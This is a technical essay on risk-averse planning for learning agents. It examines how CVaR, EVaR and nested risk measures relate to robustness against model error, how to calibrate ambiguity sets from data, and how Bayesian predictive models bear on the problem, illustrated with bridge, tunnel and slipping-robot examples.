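Chow and colleagues' recursive formula shows how this works over several steps. After the agent takes action a in state x, the opponent assigns a weight ξ(x′) to every possible next state x′. The weights must average 1 under the model's prediction P(·|x, a). If the next state is x′, the risk level for the rest of the journey changes from α to αξ(x′), so a heavily weighted state leaves the opponent less allowance for later steps. Where the model predicts the next state with certainty, that state's weight must be 1, and the risk level stays the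 same. Suppose the route to the bridge runs along a river road that the model treats as always open. The opponent cannot close the road, so it uses its whole allowance on the bridge. If landslides in fact close the road one day in five, that error is outside the ambiguity set, however small α is.

A policy can therefore lower its CVaR by avoiding danger, or by moving into parts of the world where the model is overconfident.

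### How far a small error can move CVaR

An omitted event need not be likely to matter. Behind Shapiro and Li's result on tiny contaminations is an inequality for a model that keeps P with weight 1 − ε and puts the remaining ε on a fixed cost κ. For CVaR and many other coherent measures, the risk under this contaminated model satisfies

ρ(contaminated) ≥ (1 − ε) ρ(nominal) + εκ.

For any positive ε, however small, a large enough κ makes the right-hand side as large as one likes.

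The inequality holds because these measures are concave in the probabilities, which means the risk under a mixture of two models is at least the mixture of their risks. For CVaR, concavity follows from the budget formula. At a fixed budget w, the expression w + E_P[(Z − w)⁺]/α is linear in P, and CVaR is its minimum over w. Under a mixture, both models share one budget, so the result can't be lower than if each had its own. Shapiro and Li extend the inequality to all *law-invariant* coherent measures, which depend only on the probability distribution of the cost, provided that every event with positive probability can be split into less probable events. Each such measure is the maximum of a family of concave measures, and taking the maximum preserves the inequality.

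The inequality understates what happens to CVaR. For the bridge collapse, with ε = 0.001 and κ = 1,000,000, it guarantees a figure of at least about 1,028, whereas the CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 10,028. A calculation with bounded costs shows where the extra factor of ten comes from. Let Z lie between 0 and 1, and let P′ differ from P by a mass of at most ε, so that no event's probability changes by more than ε. For any budget w between 0 and 1, the overspend (Z − w)⁺ also lies between 0 and 1, so its average changes by at most ε:

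w + E_P′[(Z − w)⁺]/α ≤ w + E_P[(Z − w)⁺]/α + ε/α.

This is true for every such w, including the one that minimises the right-hand side, so the CVaR under P′ is at most the CVaR under P plus ε/α. Swapping P and P′ gives the same bound in the other direction. The mean changes by at most ε.

The bound is attainable. A cost that is 1 with probability τ and 0 otherwise has a CVaR at level α of τ/α when τ ≤ α and 1 when τ > α. If τ is 0 in the model but 0.01 in reality, the mean is off by 0.01, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is off by 0.1, and the CVaR at α = 0.01 is off by 1, the whole range of the cost. Value at risk stays at 0 until τ exceeds α, then jumps to 1.

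Researchers in finance had found the same weakness by studying how risk measures respond to changes in the data. In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) start with 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio. At the 1% level, the value at risk is $8.887 million and the expected shortfall is $9.291 million. Adding a single loss of $20 million raises the expected shortfall by about 12%, because the new loss is one of roughly ten in the average, but hardly changes the value at risk. They prove that in large samples the effect of an added loss on expected shortfall grows linearly with the size of the loss, at a rate of 1/α, while the effect on value at risk is bounded.

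Cont and colleagues attribute the problem to a conflict between coherence and statistical robustness. They study risk measures that are weighted averages of value at risk at different levels. Such a measure is coherent only if it never gives worse cases less weight, and robust only if it gives the most extreme cases no weight at all. Only a weighting that is zero everywhere satisfies both conditions. They suggest discarding the very worst part of the distribution and averaging over the next part of the tail. The resulting measure is robust but not coherent, so it does not equal a worst-case expectation over any ambiguity set. Premise (1), the only proven part of the argument, would therefore not hold for an agent that used this measure.

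### Sensitive numbers and fragile policies

The usual reply is that a risk measure should react to possible large losses, and it is a good one. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) calls the sensitivity unsurprising, since expected shortfall was meant "as a remedy to the lack of risk sensitivity" of value at risk. It also notes that expected shortfall varies continuously if changes in the model are measured by Wasserstein distance, which treats moving a little probability a very long way as a large change. In *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012) argue that the classical definition of robustness does not suit risk measurement, and replace it with an index that trades robustness off against sensitivity to the tail.

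The reply is right about the CVaR value, but how much that value changes doesn't determine whether the policy is fragile. When the bridge's blocking probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, its CVaR rises from 28 to 37, but the agent takes the tunnel either way. With the unmodelled flood, the tunnel's computed CVaR stays at 20 even though the policy is disastrous.

Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, make this distinction precise. An investor chooses the best position under a believed model X, while the true model is Z. The *perceived* risk is the position's risk under X, and the *actual* risk is its risk under Z. They call the optimisation robust if the actual risk approaches the perceived risk as Z approaches X. This test reverses the ranking from Cont and colleagues. In three standard investment problems, optimising expected shortfall is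 generally robust, but optimising value at risk is not.

Value at risk fails because optimising it can place large losses just beyond the quantile it measures, where they are not counted. A position that loses 1,000 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise has a value at risk of 0 at α = 0.1. If the true probability is 0.101, its value at risk is 1,000. The CVaR is 1,000 in both cases, so the small error in the model does not affect it. Embrechts and colleagues find that the best positions for the two measures are often similar, with a large loss in a small set of outcomes, but CVaR already includes that loss.

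This result is evidence for CVaR over value at risk, and it concerns policies, which are what matter for an agent. But it covers only small errors, and what counts as small depends on how the distance between models is measured. If a model counts as close whenever it puts nearly all of the probability in nearly the right place, it can omit a rare, enormous loss and still count as close, and the result can fail. For that case, Embrechts and colleagues warn that minimising expected shortfall "may be as problematic as the case of VaR". A flood with probability 0.3 is a large error by any of their distance measures.

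One example from Embrechts and colleagues closely resembles the tunnel. In the first of their three problems, if an optimal position exists under expected shortfall, a constant payoff is optimal, as if the investor had bought complete insurance. The actual risk of a constant payoff equals its perceived risk whatever the true model is. This result relies on the assumption that the investor knows which positions are available and how each depends on the uncertain quantities. Full insurance does fix the investor's cost if the insurer is solvent, but the tunnel's cost of 20 is constant only in the agent's model, which has no variable for the water level.

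## The size of the ambiguity set comes from the risk level

Within the ambiguity set, the probability of an event can rise to at most 1/α times its nominal value. If the model omits a flood, its nominal probability is zero, so no choice of α can add it to the set. Designers usually choose α based on how much they dislike bad outcomes, but α also determines how wrong the model can be before the CVaR bound loses its guarantee. A designer's dislike of long detours doesn't show how carefully somebody counted the blockages.

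### A set that is too small or too large

Suppose the model gives a blockage a probability of 0.002 and the true probability is 0.2. At α = 0.1 the bridge's CVaR is

(0.002 × 100 + 0.098 × 10) / 0.1 = 11.8,

which is below the tunnel's 20. The agent takes the bridge and pays 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 on average. With a cap of 10, the opponent can raise the blocking probability only to 0.02, a tenth of its true value.

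A smaller α would have prevented the mistake. The agent switches to the tunnel when α is below 0.018, and at 0.01 the ambiguity set grows to include the true model and the bridge's CVaR reaches 28. But a designer has a reason to choose 0.01 only after learning that the modelled probability may be a hundred times too low, and they can't learn that from their attitude to risk.

Now suppose the modelled and true probabilities are both 0.02. At α = 0.1 the agent takes the tunnel at a cost of 20, although the bridge would cost 11.8 on average, and more data doesn't reduce the difference of 8.2. One blockage in 50 logged crossings and 20,000 in a million both give a nominal probability of 0.02, so the opponent can raise it to 0.2 in either case. A set derived from the counts would be far narrower for the longer log.

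A single cap also fits badly because relative errors differ between outcomes. The relative standard error of a probability p estimated from n independent observations is √((1 − p)/(np)). With 1,000 observations, that is 3% for an event of probability 0.5, 22% for one of probability 0.02 and 71% for one of probability 0.002. A cap that is about right for the rarest event is therefore much too loose for the most common one.

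Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, argue that a fixed level of caution is rarely right for an agent that is still learning. Their agent holds a belief over a list of possible environments and plans for the worst case within a Wasserstein distance ε of its average prediction. The radius ε is proportional to the Shannon entropy of the belief, a measure of how undecided it is, so the set shrinks as the agent learns. They prove that with one good state and one catastrophic state, a distance D apart, this worst case equals a CVaR at level

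θ = q / (q + ε/D),

where q is the nominal probability of the catastrophe. The formula lets one read the bridge example backwards. An allowance of 0.18 above a blocking probability of 0.02 corresponds to α = 0.1. The same allowance above 0.002 corresponds to α = 0.011. If learning cuts the allowance to 0.01, the matching level for the bridge with nominal probability 0.02 rises to 0.67. Here the designer starts from the possible error, and α comes out at the end.

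The proposal has gaps. In Ganguly and Křetínský's worked example, an agent can sprint or crawl over a bridge, and it switches to sprinting once it is 98.3% confident that the bridge is benign. A risk-neutral agent would switch at the same point, because allowing for the worst case lowers the value of both actions equally. More seriously, entropy only measures the agent's uncertainty among the listed environments. If the true environment isn't listed, the agent can become confident in a wrong one, and the radius then shrinks towards zero anyway.

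### One budget for the whole trajectory

In Chow and colleagues' proposition, the opponent has a single multiplicative budget of 1/α for the whole trajectory. With α = 0.05, the budget is 20. Split evenly over 200 steps, it allows a factor of 20^(1/200), or about 1.015, at each step. The opponent could then raise the probability of a slip from 0.05 in the model to about 0.051.

The opponent does not have to split the budget evenly. It could leave 199 steps alone and make the robot slip for certain at the remaining one, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. Chow and colleagues consider the shared budget an advantage over methods in which the worst can happen at every step. That is reasonable for an error confined to one place, such as a doorway narrower than the map shows. But if the modeller has misjudged how slippery the floor is, the same error recurs at every step.

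Suppose slips are independent, with probability 0.05 in the model and 0.06 in reality. Each slip multiplies the trajectory's density ratio by 0.06/0.05 = 1.2, and each step without a slip multiplies it by 0.94/0.95, or about 0.989. The ratio is 18.5 after 16 slips in a row and 22.2 after 17, which exceeds the limit of 20. An error of one percentage point therefore puts the true model outside the set for any task of 17 steps or more. To keep it inside for 200 steps, α would have to be 1.2^(−200), about 1.5 × 10^(−16).

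The bound for a particular cost may keep holding long after the true model has dropped out of the set. The model drops out because of a single trajectory, 17 slips in a row, which has a true probability of only about 2 × 10^(−21). Suppose the cost is the number of slips in 200 steps. The nominal mean is 10 and the true mean is 12. The CVaR at α = 0.05 is 16.8, well above the true mean, so the bound still holds.

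In tasks longer than roughly 2,100 steps, the true mean is higher than the nominal CVaR. Because the slip rate is wrong, the gap between the true mean and the nominal mean grows by 0.01 with every step. The margin that CVaR adds to the nominal mean grows only with the square root of the number of steps, because it comes from random variation in the number of slips, which partly averages out over a long task.

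### Risk applied afresh at each step

Osogami's iterated CVaR, also called *nested* risk, gives each step its own cap of 1/α, whatever happened earlier. The slip error needs a factor of only 1.2 at each step, so the nested set at α = 0.05 contains the true model for a task of any length.

The ambiguity set also contains many other models. A factor of 20 turns a slip of probability 0.05 into a certainty, and the opponent can apply it at every step. The nested CVaR of the number of slips in 200 steps is therefore 200, while the true mean is 12. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives a similar example, in which an agent using nested CVaR at α = 0.1 accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. At this level, a bad branch with probability 0.1 fills the whole tail and counts as certain. Three such branches in a row lead to an outcome with probability 0.001, which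 the nested calculation also treats as certain.

People accept this because nested risk measures prevent contradictory judgments over time. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) explains that a planner who applies one risk measure to the total remaining cost may judge plan Y riskier than plan Z in every situation that could arise tomorrow, yet judge Z riskier today. Nested measures also allow dynamic programming. However, managers who talked to Iancu and colleagues suspected that compounding risk over time would give "overly conservative" assessments.

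The suspicion is not always correct. Iancu and colleagues show that applying the same measure repeatedly can give a lower figure than applying it once. Take α = 0.5 and a journey that leads, with probability 0.4, to a state where a loss of 1 is certain, and otherwise to a state where the loss has probability 0.1. The overall probability of the loss is 0.46, so its whole-trajectory CVaR is 0.46/0.5 = 0.92. The nested calculation first finds CVaRs of 1 and 0.2 in the two states and then averages over the worst half of the journeys:

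(0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.84.

The whole-trajectory opponent does better here because lowering a probability at one step lets it raise another by more at a later step. It cuts the probability of reaching the safer state to a third of its nominal value, then multiplies the chance of a loss there by six, which keeps the product of the two factors at 2. The nested opponent can't multiply a probability by more than 2 in any one step. Neither kind of set contains the other, so a designer who switches between them changes which errors are covered as well as how many.

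The size of a nested set also depends on how the programmer divides time. Suppose a robot falls if it stumbles twice in a row, and each stumble has probability 0.1. If the model treats the two stumbles as one step, the fall has probability 0.01 and the opponent at α = 0.1 can raise it to 0.1. If the model has two steps, the opponent with the same α can make both stumbles certain, and therefore the fall. Grand-Clément points out more generally that a nested risk figure can depend on when rewards arrive as well as on the distribution of their total. Under fairly general assumptions, the entropic risk measure is the only family that avoids this dependence on timing, and its only coherent members are the two extremes, the mean and the worst case.

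Nested CVaR works well if the designer knows the size of the error. If the true slip probability at each step is at most 20% higher than the model's, the right level is α = 1/1.2, or about 0.83, which few people would call very risk-averse. The worst case is a slip rate of 0.06, and the bound for 200 steps is 12, which is exactly the true mean.

### Sets defined by relative entropy

Under CVaR's cap, a single freak trajectory can put a model outside the set. Relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is more forgiving:

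KL(Q, P) = E_Q[ ln(Q/P) ].

The average is under Q, so trajectories that Q makes very unlikely count for very little.

The worst-case form of the entropic risk measure also leads to a bound on the true expected cost. To derive both, let Q_γ be the nominal model reweighted in proportion to exp(γZ), which makes costly outcomes likelier. For any Q with finite relative entropy, writing out the definitions gives

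E_Q[Z] − KL(Q, P)/γ = (1/γ) ln E_P[exp(γZ)] − KL(Q, Q_γ)/γ.

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The left-hand side is therefore largest at Q = Q_γ, where it equals the entropic risk measure. It follows that if KL(Q*, P) is at most d, then for every γ > 0

E_Q*[Z] ≤ ( ln E_P[exp(γZ)] + d ) / γ.

Everything on the right-hand side except d comes from the nominal model. The inequality holds for every γ, so we can choose the γ that gives the lowest bound. That bound equals the highest expected cost over all models within relative entropy d of the nominal model. When d = ln(1/α), this is the *entropic value at risk* (EVaR) at level α. Ganguly and Křetínský write that choosing α is equivalent to choosing the radius −ln α, which equals ln(1/α).

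Without the term d/γ, the entropic risk measure can fall below the true mean. For the 200-step task, the relative entropy d between the true and nominal models is 0.198, and the best γ is 0.193. The entropic risk measure alone gives 10.97 slips, below the true mean of 12. Adding d/γ = 1.03 gives a bound of 12.

EVaR also deals better with long tasks. By the chain rule, the relative entropy of two trajectory distributions is the sum of the expected relative entropies at each step. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same rule to break EVaR into stages. The slip error contributes

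0.06 × ln(0.06/0.05) + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.95) = 0.00099

at each step. Slips raise the logarithm of the density ratio by 0.182, but they are rare, and the small reductions at all the other steps nearly cancel them. At α = 0.05 the radius is ln 20, or 2.996, so the true model stays in the set for about 3,000 steps.

| Measure at α = 0.05 | Slips in 200 steps | Longest task for which the set contains the true model |
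|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory CVaR | 16.8 | 16 steps |
| EVaR | 18.4 | about 3,000 steps |
| Nested CVaR | 200 | no limit |

For comparison, the nominal mean is 10 and the true mean is 12. The opponent behind EVaR sets the slip probability to 0.092 at every step. This is much closer to misjudging how slippery the floor is than one disastrous step followed by 199 normal ones would be.

EVaR is never lower than CVaR at the same α. If the density ratio never exceeds 1/α, its average logarithm cannot exceed ln(1/α), so every model in CVaR's set is also in EVaR's. The difference is large for the bridge. At α = 0.1 and a nominal blocking probability of 0.02, the EVaR is about 76 and the CVaR is 28. With the understated probability of 0.002, the EVaR is about 53, so the agent takes the tunnel. If the true probability is 0.2, that is the right choice, and EVaR's set contains the true model, whose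 relative entropy of 0.74 is within the radius of 2.3. If 0.002 is correct, however, the agent incurs a cost of 20 to avoid a mean cost of 10.18. EVaR protects against the error because its set is larger at the same α, but the designer chose α = 0.1 without knowing which of the two situations would arise.

EVaR also fails to cover persistent errors in a task without end. Grand-Clément's form of the set requires the relative entropy summed over all steps to stay below ln(1/α), so the set excludes any constant error, however small. Nested EVaR avoids this by applying the limit separately at each step, as nested CVaR does, but its set again allows too many slips. A radius of ln 20 at each step is just large enough to include a model in which a slip of probability 0.05 becomes certain, so the worst case under nested EVaR is also 200 slips. A designer can allow fewer slips by choosing the radius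 for each step directly, as *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* does, and setting it well below ln 20.

### Choosing the radius by what data could detect

Economists have a method for choosing the radius: include the alternative models that a statistician with a realistic amount of data would struggle to tell apart from the original. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) proposes this for a decision-maker who distrusts a model of the economy and wants decisions that also work under alternatives. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) recommends the method as a way to keep the amount of robustness empirically plausible.

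The calculation starts with a trial radius and its worst-case model. Suppose a statistician has T observations and picks whichever model, nominal or worst-case, makes them more likely. She can pick the worst-case model when the nominal one is true, or the reverse, and the average of these two error rates is the *detection-error probability*. At 0.5, she does no better than chance, so the data cannot rule out the worst case. Near zero, the data would almost certainly have revealed the worst-case model if it were true. The designer adjusts the radius until the probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 10%.

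For normally distributed shocks, the worst-case model shifts the mean of each shock by some amount w, measured in standard deviations. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture on this work, gives the detection-error probability in closed form as

p = Φ( −|w|√T / 2 ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The relative entropy per observation is w²/2. In Anderson and colleagues' calculations with 200 observations, a shift of 0.1 gives a detection-error probability of 24%, a shift of 0.2 gives about 8%, and a shift of 0.4 gives 0.2%. They conclude that the decision-maker can reasonably worry about shifts somewhat below 0.2, but that a shift of 0.4 would be easy to detect.

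The lecture also shows why a risk-aversion parameter is a poor substitute for this calculation. Using 235 quarters of data, it compares a model in which American consumption follows a random walk with one in which consumption returns to a steady trend. A risk-aversion coefficient of about 34 implies a detection-error probability of 10% in the random-walk model and 40% in the trend model. The same coefficient therefore implies a worst case that could probably be rejected using the data in the first model, but could hardly be distinguished from the nominal model in the second. When QuantEcon plots detection-error probability against discounted relative entropy, the curves for the two models coincide.

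The method carries over to the slipping robot. Let n be the number of recorded steps and z the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For small errors, the formula above allows a relative entropy of about 2z²/n per step. A task of H steps therefore needs a total radius of 2z²H/n, which corresponds to an EVaR level of

α = exp(−2z²H/n).

With H = 200 and a threshold of 10%, the results are as follows.

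| Recorded steps | Matching α | Worst-case slips in 200 steps | Chance of confusing slip rates of 0.05 and 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.037 | 18.8 | 38% |
| 2,000 | 0.72 | 12.6 | 16% |
| 20,000 | 0.97 | 10.8 | 0.1% |

With 200 or 2,000 recorded steps, the set contains the true slip rate of 0.06, and the worst case is above the true mean of 12. With 20,000, the worst case is below the true mean, but someone with that many records would almost certainly have noticed that the model's slip rate of 0.05 was wrong and corrected it. The matching α rises from 0.037 to 0.97 as the number of records grows, even though attitudes to slipping stay the same.

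The size of the set can therefore be chosen sensibly from the number of observations, the length of the task and a detection threshold, which is the best reply to the complaint that α is arbitrary. α alone does not specify any of these. The choice also assumes that the records come from the conditions in which the agent will work, so two hundred steps on a dry floor give no reason to trust the estimated slip rate on a wet floor.

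Anderson and colleagues concede that their statistical problem is "too simple". The task is to choose between only two models after a fixed amount of data, with both models equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake equally bad. Their decision-maker also never uses new data to improve the model because, they argue, learning would take too long to be worthwhile for someone who discounts the future. That argument is weaker for a robot that logs thousands of steps a day.

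Detectability and relative entropy can also disagree about dangers that the model treats as impossible. Suppose the tunnel never floods in the model but actually floods once in a thousand crossings. A log of 200 crossings has an 82% chance of containing no flood, so the detection-error probability is 41%, and by Anderson and colleagues' standard the flood should be taken seriously. Yet no finite relative-entropy radius includes it, because the model gives it probability zero. Ganguly and Křetínský use Wasserstein distance for this reason. In their example of a cliff that the nominal model treats as perfectly safe, the worst case within a relative-entropy radius of 0.25 gives the fall no probability and has a value of −3.4, while the worst case within a Wasserstein radius of 0.25 gives it a probability of 0.4 and has a value of −345. The two radii are in different units, though, and the Wasserstein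 radius needs its own justification.

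## Risk over outcomes and uncertainty about models

A CVaR agent whose model gives the bridge a 0.02 probability of being blocked rates it at 28, whether that probability comes from a million logged crossings or a guess. The two cases have the same *outcome risk*, the variation of results under one known model, but differ in *model uncertainty*, which is not knowing which model is true. Gathering more data reduces model uncertainty but leaves outcome risk unchanged, which is how Rigter (2022) distinguishes the two in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

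People call an agent risk-averse if it avoids either kind, so the name covers two different objectives. For a policy with total cost Z and a risk measure ρ, they are

risk over outcomes: ρ(Z), where Z varies under a single model P;

risk over models: ρ(E_M[Z]), where the model M is itself random, with distribution ν.

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, compare two risk-averse objectives. Under the first, the agent knows the transition probabilities and guards against bad random outcomes. Under the second, it averages over random outcomes within each model and guards against having the wrong model. The CVaR results in the earlier sections all concern the first objective. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, express both objectives with a utility function,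 applied either to the return or to the expected return in each model. They think the second makes more sense for self-driving cars, because such systems are nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information.

Three states of knowledge about the bridge show how much the objectives can differ at α = 0.1. In all three, the overall probability that the bridge is blocked is 0.02.

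| Belief about the blocking probability | CVaR over outcomes | CVaR over models |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.02 | 28 | 11.8 |
| 0.01 or 0.03, equally likely | 28 | 12.7 |
| 0 with weight 0.98, 1 with weight 0.02 | 28 | 28 |

CVaR over outcomes is the same in every row because it depends only on the cost distribution of one crossing. In the first row, an agent averse only to model uncertainty takes the bridge because the bridge's 11.8 is below the tunnel's 20, while an agent averse to outcome risk takes the tunnel.

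The objectives converge when the agent repeats the task many times. Suppose it crosses the same bridge every day and its owner cares about the average cost per crossing. Over many crossings, that average approaches the expected cost under whichever model is true, so the CVaR of the average approaches the CVaR over models. An agent that crosses only once doesn't get this averaging. Rigter makes a similar point about planning for the worst model in a set, which he calls natural when the policy runs many times and the fluctuations between runs cancel out.

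### What dynamic programming allows

An agent could guard against a wrong model by applying CVaR to models directly, but the best policy is then hard to compute. Ordinary dynamic programming computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, and Benyamine and colleagues asked which risk measures over models permit this.

The answer depends on whether the unknown model changes over time. *Static* transition probabilities are drawn at random once and then stay fixed, while *resampled* ones are drawn again at every step. A wrongly estimated blocking probability is usually static.

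In the static case, the one-step calculation fails even for the plain mean over models. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, an agent earns 1 for every step it takes from a starting state. After each step, it stays in that state with the same unknown probability X, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 1/2, the expected return is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. The one-step calculation gives 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.386 = 1.347. This is too low because staying once is evidence that X is high, and a value that depends only on the state doesn't account for that evidence.

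Their main theorem covers risk measures that, like CVaR, are monotone and law-invariant. In the static setting, only the best case and the worst case over models satisfy the dynamic programming equations. In the resampled setting, the mean also satisfies them. No other measure in this class does in either setting, even when uncertainty about each state is independent of uncertainty about the others. If monotonicity is replaced with a form of continuity that CVaR also has, no measure satisfies the equations in the static setting, and only the mean does in the resampled setting.

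The proof starts from a small decision problem that forces any eligible measure to be additive for independent quantities, so that ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y). CVaR does not have this property. Suppose each of two independent models has a 10% chance of an error that causes a loss of 1. At α = 0.1 each has a CVaR of 1, but the CVaR of the total is (0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 1.1 rather than 2, because the two errors seldom occur together. The entropic risk measure fails an earlier requirement, positive homogeneity.

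A designer who wants CVaR over models therefore has several options, each with a drawback. Optimising for the worst case restores dynamic programming but ignores probabilities, so a model with one chance in a million counts as much as the most likely one. Nested CVaR over models also restores dynamic programming, but it is a different objective whose value is harder to interpret. The designer can instead add information to the state, such as the history so far, but this makes the problem much larger. Improving a policy directly by gradient steps is also possible, but is not guaranteed to find the best one. Benyamine and colleagues list the complexity of the CVaR problem as unknown. Earlier work had proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard for two closely related problems with static models, maximising the mean over models and maximising a quantile, so an efficient general method seems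 unlikely. The theorem limits how designers can compute with CVaR over models, but does not address whether CVaR is a good objective.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that separating risk over outcomes from uncertainty about models is unnecessary. On this view, a planner who is unsure of the blocking probability should weight each candidate model by its posterior probability and plan with the mixture, called the predictive model, rather than with a single estimate. The nominal model P is then this mixture, so it already includes the model uncertainty, and an ambiguity set around P is built around all the candidates together.

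This is the best defence of the inference from risk aversion to robustness, and a short lemma supports it. Let the candidates be P₁, …, P_k with weights w₁, …, w_k, and let P̄ = w₁P₁ + … + w_kP_k. No term in this sum is negative, so P̄(ω) ≥ w_i P_i(ω) for every outcome ω, and therefore

P_i(ω) / P̄(ω) ≤ 1/w_i.

If w_i is at least α, the density ratio stays within CVaR's cap of 1/α. Candidate i then lies in the ambiguity set, so its expected cost is at most the CVaR computed under P̄. Premise (3) of the inference, that the true model lies in the set, follows from the more concrete claim that the true model is one of the candidates and has a weight of at least α.

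Suppose the agent gives weight 0.9 to a blocking probability of 0.02 and weight 0.1 to one of 0.5. The predictive blocking probability is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, and the predictive CVaR at α = 0.1 is

(0.068 × 100 + 0.032 × 10) / 0.1 = 71.2.

The expected cost under the second candidate is 55, below the bound. The CVaR over models is also 55, because the second candidate makes up exactly the worst tenth of the posterior.

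The difference between 71.2 and 55 comes from outcome risk. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) proves a general form of this decomposition. In it, an imagined opponent can multiply a candidate's weight by one factor and the transition probabilities within that candidate by others, provided that the product of these factors along any trajectory is at most 1/α. If the opponent applies the full factor of 1/α to the second candidate's weight, the mean cost rises to 55. If it instead makes blockages ten times more likely under both candidates, the overall blocking probability rises to 0.68 and the mean cost to 71.2. Because the opponent can always choose to reweight only the candidates, the predictive CVaR is never below the CVaR over models at the same α.

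The lemma also fixes a weakness of whole-trajectory CVaR, whose ambiguity set can exclude the true model when a task is long. For the slipping robot, the set at α = 0.05 no longer contained the true slip rate of 0.06 after 16 steps. If the robot's posterior gives that rate a weight of at least 0.05, the set contains it for a task of any length, because ω in the lemma can be an entire trajectory. A continuous posterior gives no single model a positive weight, but the same argument bounds the average expected cost over any group of models with a combined weight of at least α.

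For this to work, the mixture must be over whole trajectories. Averaging the transition probabilities at each step and then treating the steps as independent produces a different model, and agents that planned with it did badly in experiments by Rigter and colleagues. In their betting game, an agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to six times at unknown odds that probably favour it. The prior on the chance of winning is a beta distribution with mean 10/11. If every bet has that average chance of winning, the probability of six losses in a row is about one in 1.8 million. Under the full prior it is about one in 54, because an agent that keeps losing has probably drawn bad odds. An agent that planned with the averaged model at α = 0.03 had nothing left, on average, in the worst 3% of games. Agents that planned with the full mixture hardly bet and kept essentially all of their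 10 units.

In a second test, a simulated car chose between road types with unknown delays. At α = 0.2, Rigter and colleagues' method had an average return of 27.8 in the worst fifth of runs, compared with 20.4 for planning with the averaged model and 21.5 for a risk-neutral Bayesian planner. The risk-neutral planner had a higher mean return across all runs, 50.2 compared with 38.3 for Rigter and colleagues' method. In both tests the experimenters drew the true environment from the same prior that the agent used, so the agent's prior was correct by construction.

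A prior that gives floods enough probability can keep the agent out of the tunnel even if it has never seen a flood. Suppose the agent lists "dry" and "flooded" as possible results of entering the tunnel and starts with a uniform prior on the flood probability. After n dry crossings, the predictive probability of a flood is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.005 when n = 200. If each flood has a cost of 1,000, the tunnel's CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 68.5, compared with 28 for the bridge. The agent avoids the tunnel until it has records of more than 1,200 dry crossings.

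### Light candidates and missing ones

The lemma does not guarantee the bound for a candidate with a weight below α. If the second bridge model has weight w, the predictive CVaR at α = 0.1 is 28 + 432w. This falls below the model's expected cost of 55 when w is less than 1/16. At w = 0.05, for example, the CVaR is 49.6 and the bound fails.

The obvious remedy is to set α to the smallest posterior weight that the designer is unwilling to neglect. This ties α to evidence rather than to a general taste for caution. However, the weights depend on the prior as well as the data, and data are least informative about rare dangers. One designer might start with a uniform prior on the probability of flooding, and another with a prior so concentrated near zero that 200 dry crossings hardly change it. Both can compute a CVaR at 0.1 and cite the lemma, even though their posterior weights differ.

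A true model missing from the list is a harder problem, because learning can make it worse. Suppose the real blocking probability is 0.15 and the candidates are still 0.02 and 0.5. After 100 crossings with 15 blockages, the record is about 7,500 times as likely under the first candidate as under the second. With prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the posterior odds favour the first by about 67,000 to one. The CVaR over models has fallen from 55 to 11.8, so an agent that minimises it takes the bridge, whose true mean cost is 23.5.

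The predictive CVaR for a single crossing falls only to 28, which is still above 23.5, so an agent that minimises it takes the tunnel. Here the outcome-averse agent benefits because its ambiguity set does not shrink as data accumulate, a property that looked like a defect in the previous section. But the protection fades over repeated crossings, because the CVaR of the average cost per crossing approaches 11.8.

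### Methods that apply risk to models

Several research groups have built agents that plan with a distribution over models. The agents differ in how they work around the dynamic programming obstacle and in where the distribution comes from.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) uses gradient steps. Its stated objective is the average expected return over the worst fraction ε of simulated models, which is CVaR over models. But in each round the algorithm samples 240 models, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy on the worst fraction of the runs. A run can be bad because the model is unfavourable or because of bad luck within it, so the algorithm approximates the predictive CVaR instead. For the two-candidate bridge, the predictive CVaR is 71.2 and the stated objective is 55. The difference probably matters little in the paper's main test, a simulated one-legged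 hopping robot whose results within a given model vary mainly with its starting position.

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained policies for a simulated robot with a single torso mass, and the robot fell over when the mass was slightly different. A policy trained on a distribution of masses, with ε = 0.1, worked over the whole range tested. They then fixed the mass at 6 in every training model, varied only friction, damping and inertia, and tested on other masses. The resulting policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the training models had varied in mass. This is encouraging evidence about errors outside the model distribution, but no theorem about CVaR predicts it, because every reweighting of the training models still has a mass of 6.

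The same researchers also let the robot learn from real trajectories. They started it with a distribution centred far from the true mass and friction. After five trajectories, it found a policy that hopped without falling, and within ten rounds the distribution moved close to the true values. For this to work, they had to sample candidate models uniformly instead of from the prior. They report that adaptation is fast and reliable only if the true model "does not have very low probability in the prior", and call this a general drawback of Bayesian adaptation.

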